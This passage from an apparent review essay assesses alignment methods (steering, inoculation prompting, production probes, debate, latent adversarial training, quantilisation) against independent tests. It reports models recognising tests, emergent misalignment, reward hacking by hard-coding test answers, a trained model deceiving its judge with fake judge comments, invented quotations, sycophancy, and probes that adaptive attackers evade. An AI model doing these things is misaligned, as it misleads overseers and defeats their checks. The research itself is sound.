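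Before Anthropic tried steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had reason to suspect that the model recognized tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for artificial scenarios became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. Steering against such features made the model much less likely to mention that it was in a test. In some cases the model also behaved worse, though still at least as well as earlier Claude models.

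The 8% figure is strong evidence that the original 0% was too reassuring. It is less clear whether the model would misbehave 8% of the time outside a test. Steering might disturb a model in ways that have nothing to do with test awareness, so these experiments need comparison vectors of the same strength that are unrelated to testing. Independent groups can't easily repeat the work because only Anthropic has access to the activations.

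Anthropic used steering again in 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview, where a feature's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering has therefore held up mainly in that people still use it. The independent tests suggest that it works for some concepts and inputs but is not a dependable way to control a model.

### Inoculation prompting

In October 2025, two groups proposed a way to stop a model from learning a bad habit. Developers ask for the habit in the training prompts, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. Both groups called the method inoculation prompting and used that name as the main title of their papers.

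In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tested the method on something harmless. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples during training, the model reliably answered in French.

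Their more serious target was emergent misalignment. A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to behave badly in general, for example by giving dangerous advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training prompt nearly eliminated the general misbehaviour on three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A control prompt with similar wording to an effective one, but no mention of the unwanted trait, had no such effect.

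In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method in four other settings. In one, they trained a small model on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before. It seems to have learned to write valid code from the examples without learning to cheat.

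Both groups gave the same explanation, that training changes a model more when the model gives the training answer a low probability. The loss for an answer is −ln p, where p is that probability. If the model would cheat with a probability of 10%, the loss on a cheating answer is 2.3. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.1, so training on the answer changes the model little.

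If the explanation is right, prompts that make the untrained model misbehave more should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues found this correlation in four of five cases, with values between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, yet some still worked. The method was also sensitive to wording. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution were right, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

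### The 2026 tests of inoculation

Follow-up work came quickly, but much of it was by people who had helped propose the method. In February 2026 Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, two of Tan's co-authors, published *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which repeated or extended seven of the original setups. They suspected that almost any fixed sentence might produce part of the method's effect. If every training example begins with a fact about Venus, the model may learn to misbehave only when that fact is present, and so look harmless without it.

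Irrelevant sentences reduced unwanted behaviour in several setups, occasionally as much as real inoculation prompts did. The real prompts often suppressed the wanted behaviour too. Varying their wording restored the wanted behaviour, but usually some of the unwanted behaviour as well. Riché and Warncke trained only one model per condition and had trouble reproducing two of the setups. They concluded that the earlier results were sound but that some measured effects were probably too large.

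*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports more favourable results. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% and worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. Riché and Warncke's explanation can't account for this, because it implies that the model should misbehave freely when the prompt is present.

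The most damaging results came six months after the proposal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that would bring the bad behaviour back. Of the five researchers, only Daniel Tan had helped propose the method.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions and answers mixed with 90 harmless-looking answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. A model trained on this data may claim to be Hitler when a question uses a particular format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

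| Measure | No inoculation | Inoculated, no system prompt | Inoculated, with the training prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to be Hitler | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models | Nearly 100% |
| Misaligned answers to other questions | 11% | 6% | 13% |

Repeating the training prompt can bring the behaviour back. On some of the models, "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought it back, as did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only after prompts very close to the one used in training. In the insecure-code experiment, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers that the original model didn't give.

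Tan and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this in their first paper, where telling an inoculated model that it wrote insecure code could make it misbehave more widely. An ordinary safety test would miss the problem because it wouldn't include prompts like those used in training.

AI companies mostly use the method in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on answers it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues approximated this by having GPT-4.1 write the training answers. With the training prompt, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's later answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training data. The related and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Another model in the study didn't benefit, so developers can't assume this kind of training solves the problem.

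Results from actual reinforcement learning also differ. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models learned to exploit a faulty test nearly 100% of the time, then almost entirely stopped once researchers removed the instruction used in training. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that a study by Wong and colleagues found only partial protection against reward hacking.

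Inoculation prompting seems to have failed on sycophancy for a reason the first test couldn't reveal. Wichers and colleagues had counted how often a model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem, and inoculation lowered that number. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examined what the models did instead of agreeing. With the inoculation prompt after the user's message, agreement fell by 20.9 percentage points on average, but models rejected the wrong answer and gave the right one in fewer than 0.6% of cases. They refused the task, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake. The original measure had counted all these responses as improvements.

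### Repairs and use

Researchers have already proposed several repairs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) attributes some of the trouble to putting the same prompt before every example, which gives the model no evidence that good behaviour should appear without the prompt. It proposes stratified inoculation, which adds examples of good behaviour without the prompt.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the sentence with a small set of extra weights that already produce the unwanted behaviour. They attach these weights during training and remove them afterwards. This works even if no prompt can bring out the behaviour, as with hate speech that a model refuses to write. In nine setups, the simplest version suppressed unwanted behaviour more strongly than prompts did and left fewer accidental triggers, but it lost more of the wanted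 behaviour. The researchers warn that their margins of error are wide.

Africa and Holmes use a made-up word, which they teach to the model and then delete from its vocabulary before release so that no user can type it. With stratified inoculation, typing the English instruction made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned where the effect could be measured. With the deleted word, the figure was at most 8%. The method again failed on sycophancy and harassment. It also hides the bad behaviour without removing it. When Africa and Holmes simulated an attacker who uses the model's weights to search for a prompt, the behaviour came back almost as strongly as after stratified inoculation in one model and about half as strongly in another, but the attack failed on the third.

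Anthropic adopted inoculation long before anyone had settled these questions. Africa and Holmes, citing its risk reports, say Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup protection for Claude Mythos Preview. That seems a reasonable use for a method that takes little effort and has known gaps, as long as nobody relies on it alone. Independent evidence supports the claim that inoculation reduces bad behaviour under ordinary prompts, but the method would look less successful if judged by whether it eliminates the behaviour.

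### Linear probes in production

Linear probes are harder to classify because people have used them for different purposes. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced them in 2016 to study what the layers of a network compute. The use relevant here, monitoring for dangerous requests, is much more recent. The probes that beat SAEs in 2025 did so in research experiments, which did not establish whether they would work in a product used by millions of people.

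Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems, so an imprecise detector would block a lot of legitimate work. The researchers report that their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind now uses in public versions of Gemini.

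A probe costs little to run because it uses activations that the model has already computed. Having a second language model read every request might double the cost of running the first. The best probes made about as few errors classifying requests as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

A plain linear probe wasn't good enough, though. In its usual form, it scores each token and takes the average over the whole text:

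score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

where n is the number of tokens, xⱼ is the list of activations at token j and w is the list of learned weights. Suppose ten tokens of a dangerous request score 8 each and everything else scores 0. In a text of 100 tokens, the average is 0.8. If the same request is buried in 10,000 tokens, it falls to 0.008, and the probe will probably miss it.

The design the researchers chose passes the activations through a small neural network, takes a weighted average of the scores in each ten-token window, with more weight on important tokens, and uses the highest average. In the example, that would be 8 for both texts. This design is no longer linear, so the method that reached the product is a modified version of the 2016 one. Training ordinary probes on long texts gave similar results but required more than ten times the resources.

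Combining a probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave a lower error rate than using either alone, though the margins of error were again wide. The probe classified the requests it scored very high or very low and passed the uncertain ones, only 8% of the total, to Flash.

The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their requests to get past the detector, and that preventing such attacks may be impossible. This is also a company's account of its own system, and some of the researchers took part in the 2025 experiments that favoured probes over SAEs. But they used difficult test data and strong baselines, and they reported where the probes failed. There is good independent evidence that probes can detect concepts people can label and need little compute to do so, but the evidence on how they perform in production still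 comes from the company that runs them.

### What these methods share

All of these methods are simple enough to explain in a few sentences, and most take little work to try. Steering needs two texts and an addition to the model's activations, while inoculation needs one extra sentence in the training prompts. Other people could therefore repeat the experiments on small open models and find the faults within months. Constitutional AI is a partial exception because it requires a lot of training, but researchers could still test the use of AI labels separately.

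The people who proposed these methods also claimed fairly little for them. Wichers and colleagues listed two limitations: developers must know in advance which behaviour to prevent, and inoculation sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful instructions. Christiano and colleagues promised to teach agents what people preferred, which is very different from teaching them what is true. A company that uses a method like this as one of several protections can tolerate faults that would be unacceptable if the method were its only protection.

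These methods probably held up more because their claims were modest than because they were simple. CCS was just as simple, and other researchers could repeat it just as easily, which is how Roger and Emmons found its problems so soon. But it was proposed in the hope that it would recover the truth on questions nobody could check, and working most of the time isn't enough for that.

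## Methods that waited years for a serious test

Inoculation prompting's most damaging tests came six months after it was proposed, while debate's first independent test came after four years. Latent adversarial training, proposed in 2019, was not tested on language models for about five years, and quantilisation, proposed in 2015, still has not been. These slow cases are the comparison group for the quick ones, though only debate has a long enough record to examine in detail.

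### How a weak judge could check a strong debater

Irving and colleagues hoped that debate could settle questions far too large for the judge to check directly. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, so her opponent, Bob, points to it and Alice has to split it again. After about 20 rounds, the dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test.

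In a debate between perfect players, an efficient judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one agent's answer is limited to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Irving and colleagues called this an analogy, since real debaters aren't perfect and human judges aren't algorithms.

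An experiment with handwritten digits gave debate some support. Even when the judge saw only four pixels instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. But that accuracy depended on making the liar name a false digit in advance. Without that requirement, accuracy reached only 59.7% with four pixels, and with six it fell from 88.9% to 74.4%.

They also built a website where two people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to the judge. They found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but left formal trials for later. That November, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed two open questions: whether telling the truth is still easier than lying when the facts are hard to check, and whether people can judge a debate between agents more persuasive than themselves.

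### Arguments too tangled to refute

Language models were still too weak for such debates in 2020, so researchers used people as debaters. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes trials in which the debaters argued about physics problems, such as what happens to a floating iceberg, before human judges. These tests were not independent, because Christiano had co-written the original proposal, but the team was looking for ways to break the method and found several.

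Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the team made both sides state explicit claims and then argue about one claim at a time. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was to let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the argument had continued, which is easy to arrange with AI debaters.

The team had no remedy for what it called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater makes many claims that support the false answer, each with about a 50% chance of being true. If ten such claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 1,024. The argument almost certainly contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where.

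This breaks the method that worked for prime numbers, because Bob can no longer tell which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that nobody has managed to factor. The honest debater uses a reliable test to show that the number has factors. The dishonest one picks a value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge in practice, but they believed they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they had been studying.

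An honest argument can also depend on many steps, so the judge can't distrust every complicated argument. If a 1,000-step argument contains one mistake, checking ten random steps finds it only 1% of the time.

Theorists have since designed new rules to deal with this, including prover-estimator debate, published in 2025. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a simpler version with stronger guarantees for the same class of problems, roughly those where small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. These guarantees are mathematical, so they don't show how people or trained models would behave under the new rules.

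### Reading questions, from failure to partial success

The first independent tests came in 2022 and were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one convincing argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help other people, who hadn't read the whole text, choose between the answers.

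The obvious objection to this test was that it left out replies, which are a normal and important part of debate. In October 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The judges still did about equally well with or without the arguments, and the researchers concluded that debate isn't a helpful format for questions of this kind.

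A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported the opposite for a different version of the same task. The researchers hired experienced debaters, some through New York University's debate team. Judges could see only the quotes from the story that the debaters chose to reveal. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the correct answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Judges were significantly more accurate with debate and needed less information. More skilled debaters also made debate work better and consultancy work worse, which gives some hope that debate will remain useful as AI systems improve.

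Two of the researchers, Samuel Bowman and Vishakh Padmakumar, had also worked on the two-turn study. They tried again after their own negative result, changing the length of the debates, the debaters, the way judges saw the evidence, and the baseline. The new baseline, an adviser who is wrong half the time, is easier to beat than a judge who works without arguments, so the 2023 result only partly reverses the 2022 results.

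GPT-4 debaters had not helped the judges in 2023, but in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges answer questions about texts hidden from them. They also found that choosing more persuasive arguments helped the judges further.

Consultancy may have looked worse than it should in some of this work. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, the AI judge in one earlier experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that does this whether or not the consultant is right has an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%, the same as guessing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* therefore used a judge trained to give better-calibrated verdicts. Debate was still the only method under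 which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

### When the judge can see everything

Hiding the text gives debaters an advantage over the judge, but a rather artificial one. Someone who supervises a more capable AI system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them. A debate over a hidden story may help the judge only because the debaters find the right quotes.

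*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker language models as judges. It compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than in the experiments with hidden texts. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat the judge's own answers.

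*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigated when debate does help in this setting. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a copy of that model decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Their version of consultancy was fairer than most earlier ones because the adviser defended its own answer instead of an assigned one. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

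| Debater and judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Change in judge's score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points, not significant |
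| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points, not significant |

The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain which pairs benefited. It was 8.5 points for the first pair and 8.7 for the fourth, yet only the first gained anything. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers note that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

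Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, which is good news for anyone who wants an affordable way to supervise models. But the original argument for debate depended on a long exchange that narrows a disagreement until the judge can settle it, and this experiment gives little support to the idea that the long exchange helps.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a similar result in 2026 by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting those most likely to win. Adding a critic generally improved the solutions, but selecting stronger critiques added no significant benefit. A round of rebuttals helped on two kinds of task but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. The main experiments used only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

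### Judges with opinions

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe whatever they wanted to believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this using claims about COVID-19 and human judges with mainstream or sceptical views. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Language models given similar personas reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

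The latest human trial is less encouraging about AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people about little-known scientific developments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements, with no secret information on either side. People chose the correct statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

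By design, about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, so the low starting point is partly artificial. The final accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing between two statements. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had suggested combining several judges' votes. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance.

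Debate had mixed results with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop may have been due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the human judges did.

### Training a model through debate

Most of these studies tested whether debate helps a judge, but the 2018 proposal was to train AI systems through debate, in the hope that they would learn to be honest. Training puts far more pressure on the judge, because a model can practise exploiting the same judge's weaknesses thousands of times.

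*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest test of this idea so far. The researchers, working at Google DeepMind, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult mathematics problems. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged it. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The writer's reward was the share of votes the solution won, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

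The baseline model learned to deceive the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments written as if by the judge or the critic. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

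Debate reached 74.7, closing about 45% of the gap between training with a fallible judge (72.6) and training with correct answers (77.3). More importantly, its accuracy didn't fall after peaking. Developers who lack correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

The critic hadn't become honest, though. In early experiments it won almost every time by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They think a critic will learn to fool the judge unless something restricts it. They told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode the instruction and it learned to quibble with them. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. An extra rebuttal helped in that case, which is some evidence for longer debates.

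Debate passed this independent test, which had a sensible baseline. But the problems had clear answers, while debate is mainly meant for supervising work that nobody can easily check. The researchers also acknowledge that they somewhat overstated their statistical confidence by counting repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### Whether better models made the difference

Debate failed in the 2022 studies but succeeded in the 2023 trials, probably because the later trials had better debaters and a different design. Improvements in models can't explain this first reversal, since people wrote the arguments in both years. Researchers could already have hired student debaters in 2018.

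The later results depended more on better models. GPT-4 was not a useful debater in the 2023 study, and only the three most capable pairs benefited in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. Training the dialogue systems of 2018 through debates in ordinary language would also have been hopeless. So the original authors had a good reason to postpone testing that kind of training, but not to postpone testing whether people can judge debates between other people.

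Stronger models can also ruin a test. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 research update, reports that the models did so well on several datasets that they left no room to measure improvement. Other datasets had too many wrong labels. According to the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, another team had to limit its model's reasoning because the model had nearly mastered the problems before training. Researchers who wait for stronger models therefore also need harder questions with reliable answers.

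The early negative results on debate did little harm because people kept working on it. If everyone had accepted the negative conclusion from October 2022, the field would have quickly rejected debate, and that rejection would have looked well supported despite being at least partly wrong.

### Training against harmful internal states

Developers often make models safer through adversarial training, in which they search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This search can miss some of those prompts. Latent adversarial training, which alignment researchers discussed in 2019, disturbs the model's activations instead. A suitable disturbance may bring out bad behaviour that the model is capable of, even when nobody knows which prompt would cause it.

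Let h be the activations that a prompt produces at some layer, g the rest of the model and y the response the developers want. They train the model to reduce

loss = max L(g(h + δ), y), over all disturbances δ no larger than ε

where L measures how far the response is from the one they want. At each step, one procedure looks for the most damaging disturbance, and another adjusts the model to behave well despite it.

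Suppose a model obeys a harmful request whenever its score, w·h, is above zero, where w has length 2. A disturbance of size 1 to h can raise the score by at most 2. A model with a score of −1 normally refuses but would obey under the worst disturbance. It needs a score below −2 to be safe against all disturbances of that size, so training creates a safety margin.

The first tests on language models came in 2024. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes two versions from that year, one with general disturbances and one with disturbances aimed at particular harmful behaviours. The study applied disturbances at the fourth layer of Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and compared the result with more conventional safety training.

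The method seems to work. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that it makes models more robust, but also that it needs over 150,000 training examples and can severely reduce the models' usefulness. That paper and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) instead train models to keep desirable personality traits under disturbance. *Latent Personality Alignment* reports similar robustness with about a thousandth of the examples. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the amount of computation required.

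Several groups are still building on the idea seven years later. Most of this work measures how well models resist hostile prompts, which is only a proxy for the larger hope of removing bad behaviour that no known prompt reveals. A disturbance that makes a current model comply with a harmful request may be quite unlike the internal state of a future model that decides to deceive its developers.

### An idea still waiting

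Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2015 as a way to limit the damage from a badly chosen goal. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest score, even if the score is high only because people defined it wrongly. A quantiliser starts with a source of fairly safe actions, such as those a person might take. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Choosing from the top fraction can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was originally. The expected harm therefore obeys

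expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the original source

If a person would choose a disastrous plan once in a million times and q is 1%, the quantiliser chooses it at most once in 10,000 times. An ordinary optimiser would choose the disastrous plan every time if that plan had the highest score. But the quantiliser's risk adds up with use, and over 10,000 such decisions it could still be expected to cause one disaster.

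No published trial appears to have tested quantilisation as a safety method on a frontier model, although researchers have tried it in small artificial settings. A closely related method, choosing the best of n random answers, is common. It makes any answer at most n times as likely, so a similar guarantee applies. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, choosing the best of up to 20 solutions according to a weak judge sometimes reduced accuracy. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows harm to grow up to twentyfold, but it shows that even limited optimisation can go wrong quite soon.

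Quantilisation has neither held up nor failed, since nobody has given it a test that it could fail. The only reasonable choice is to leave such cases out of the comparison, because other people's lack of interest in an idea isn't evidence against it, and an idea can avoid refutation forever if nobody tests it.

### Why some tests come late

Some methods waited years for a serious test because the available models were too weak to run it, as with debates between language models in 2018. Waiting helps in such cases, because an early experiment would mostly measure the models' incompetence. Even so, researchers can often test part of the idea with people or with a simpler task. The 2020 debate trials, for example, revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments well before models could debate properly.

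Other ideas make no measurable prediction. Quantilisation has this difficulty when the harm is very rare. To show with 95% confidence that a disaster happens less than once in 10,000 decisions, researchers would need about 30,000 trials without one. Stronger models don't make this easier. Someone has to find a better measurement, such as how often the quantiliser makes a harmless mistake that the source it samples from makes once in a hundred times.

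The third cause of delay is that nobody is working on the idea. Weak models probably don't explain most of the delay for latent adversarial training, since researchers could have tried it on small networks in 2019. They also don't explain why quantilisation still hasn't had a serious test, because current language models can already supply a varied source of actions. Waiting longer won't help these ideas unless someone uses the time to design the experiments.

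## Whether speed or the strength of the test explains the outcomes

Debate was first tested independently four years after it was proposed, and that test was still misleading because it left out the rebuttals. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) passed its first test in the month it was proposed, but nearly all of the ten datasets used made truth easy to find. Despite the difference in speed, both tests were poor ways to distinguish a method that works from one that doesn't.

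This suggests a third view, that the date of a test matters much less than its strength. A strong test is one that a working method will probably pass and a useless method will probably fail.

### What a single result is worth

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, and 200 of them work. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for alignment research.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
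|---|---|---|
| Chance that a working idea passes | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that a useless idea passes | 30% | 5% |
| Working ideas that pass, out of 200 | 120 | 160 |
| Useless ideas that pass, out of 800 | 240 | 40 |
| Share of passing ideas that work | 33% | 80% |
| Share of failing ideas that work | 12.5% | 5% |

Before any test, the chance that an idea works is 20%. Passing the weak test raises it to 33%, and failing lowers it to 12.5%. Passing the strong test raises it to 80%, and failing lowers it to 5%. The calculation does not depend on when the test happens.

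The medical researcher John Ioannidis used the same reasoning to argue that many published findings are wrong. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives the share of positive findings that are true as

(1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

where R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses that a field tests, 1 − β is the chance that a study supports a true one, and α is the chance that it supports a false one. For the weak test, R is 200/800 = 0.25, so the share is 0.15/0.45, or 33%.

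The result depends heavily on R. If only 5% of ideas work, passing a strong test raises an idea's chance of working to only 46%. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, suggests that low odds before a study begins may be a greater threat to medical research than the hunt for significant results. The same could be true of alignment research, where nobody knows what share of new ideas would work on much more capable systems.

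A weak test is better for deciding what to test next than for deciding what to abandon. Suppose a strong test takes ten times as much work as a weak one, and the two make their mistakes independently. If researchers give all 1,000 ideas the weak test and then give the strong test to the 360 that pass, they do the work of 460 strong tests and end up with 96 working ideas and 12 useless ones. If they use only strong tests, the same amount of work covers 460 ideas and leaves them with about 74 working ones and 18 useless ones.

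So quick, weak tests can help a field even though each result provides little evidence. But in this example 80 working ideas also fail the weak test, and the field loses them for good if people treat that failure as final.

### When repeated tests add little

Researchers can make up for weak tests by running several, as long as the tests fail for different reasons. Each weak pass doubles the odds that an idea works, because a working idea is twice as likely to pass as a useless one. Three independent passes therefore raise the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, or a 67% chance. A fourth raises the chance to 80%, the same as one strong pass.

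However, only 13% of working ideas would pass all four weak tests (0.6⁴), while 80% would pass the strong one. Researchers who rely on a long series of weak tests can be confident about the ideas that survive, but they discard most of the ideas that work. The problem with testing a method in only three settings is an example of this.

If the tests share a flaw, the later ones add very little evidence. Suppose a useless idea that passes the first of three tests has a 90% chance of passing each of the other two, because the same flaw helps it every time, while a working idea has a 95% chance. An idea with a 33% chance of working after the first pass then has only a 36% chance after all three.

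CCS was tested on ten datasets, but they provided less independent evidence than ten separate tests would. They shared features, such as an equal number of each answer, that Canavan and colleagues warn can make methods like CCS look better than they are.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that mistakes of this kind could lead people to release a dangerous system. The four researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that alignment studies often share assumptions and methods, so a safety assessment that treats them as independent could be badly wrong even if every study is correct. The four, who include debate's co-inventor Geoffrey Irving, say that debate and similar ways of supervising AI may not work for this problem because those methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

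### Judging a test before the result is in

People can easily call a test strong after it has exposed a fault, or weak after it has missed one. If they judge strength only after seeing the result, the strength view fits any outcome and can't be used to predict one.

One remedy is to try the test on methods whose quality is already known. Canavan and colleagues did this by including a probe with random weights and a probe trained on the correct answers. If these two score about the same, the test's scores for the methods in between mean little. Chanin checked benchmarks for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the same way, by including a perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones alongside the trained ones.

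Chanin also checked whether the benchmarks could distinguish similar SAEs. He trained four variants of one design, three times each from different random starting points, and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance, and four of those measured only how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations. On several others, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training, so a designer who relied on one of those measures after a single round would mostly be choosing a variant by luck.

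The measures also disagreed. The average rank correlation between them was 0.44 when the SAEs were very different, but only 0.08, or almost no agreement, for the similar SAEs. Chanin warns that unreliable benchmarks lead researchers to put effort into changes that only look better and to overlook real improvements.

Known examples can't reveal every fault. For example, a random probe would not have exposed CCS's tendency to pick up a character's opinion, because nobody had yet thought of that mistake. But researchers can at least use known examples to estimate a test's pass rates before relying on it.

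### The cases side by side

The table compares nine methods. It leaves out linear probes as monitors because probes began as a research tool and their use as monitors has no clear proposal date.

| Method | Proposed | First test | Independent test | Purpose | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilisation | 2015 | Small artificial settings | None | Limit the harm from a badly chosen goal | Untested on frontier models |
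| Training on human preferences | 2017 | 2017 | By 2023 | Get a system to do what people judge to be good | In wide use, but also teaches people's errors |
| Debate | 2018 | 2018, with images | 2022 | Let a weak judge supervise a stronger model | In development, with mixed results |
| Latent adversarial training | 2019 | 2024, on language models | From 2025 | Remove bad behaviour that no known prompt reveals | Makes models more robust, but the larger aim is untested |
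| SAEs | 2022 | 2022 | 2025 | Split activations into readable concepts | Useful for exploration, worse than probes at detection |
| CCS | December 2022 | December 2022 | March 2023 | Find what a model takes to be true | Rejected, though work on related methods continues |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | December 2022 | 2023, AI labels only | Let a model judge harmlessness in place of people | In use at Anthropic |
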